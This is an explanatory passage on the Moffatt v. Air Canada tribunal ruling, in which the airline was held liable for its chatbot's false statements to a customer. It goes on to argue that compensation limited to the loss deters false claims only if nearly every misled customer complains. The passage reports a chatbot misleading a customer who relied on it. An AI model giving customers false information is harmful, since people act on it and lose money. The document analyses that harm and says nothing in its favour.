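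The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, whether from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It found that the company had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

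The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts, but its reasoning fits the usual rule that a business is responsible for what it tells its customers. The decision also gives operators a reason to test their agents, as Hanson expected of legal liability.

That reason is weak if few customers complain. Moffatt had saved a screenshot of the conversation and was willing to pursue a fairly small sum. If only one misled passenger in twenty did the same, the airline's expected damages would be about C$33 for each passenger who overpaid by C$650. Compensation that only covers the loss therefore deters a false claim only when nearly every victim seeks it. When customers rarely detect false claims, the penalty has to exceed the harm, as a warrant or a regulator's fine can.
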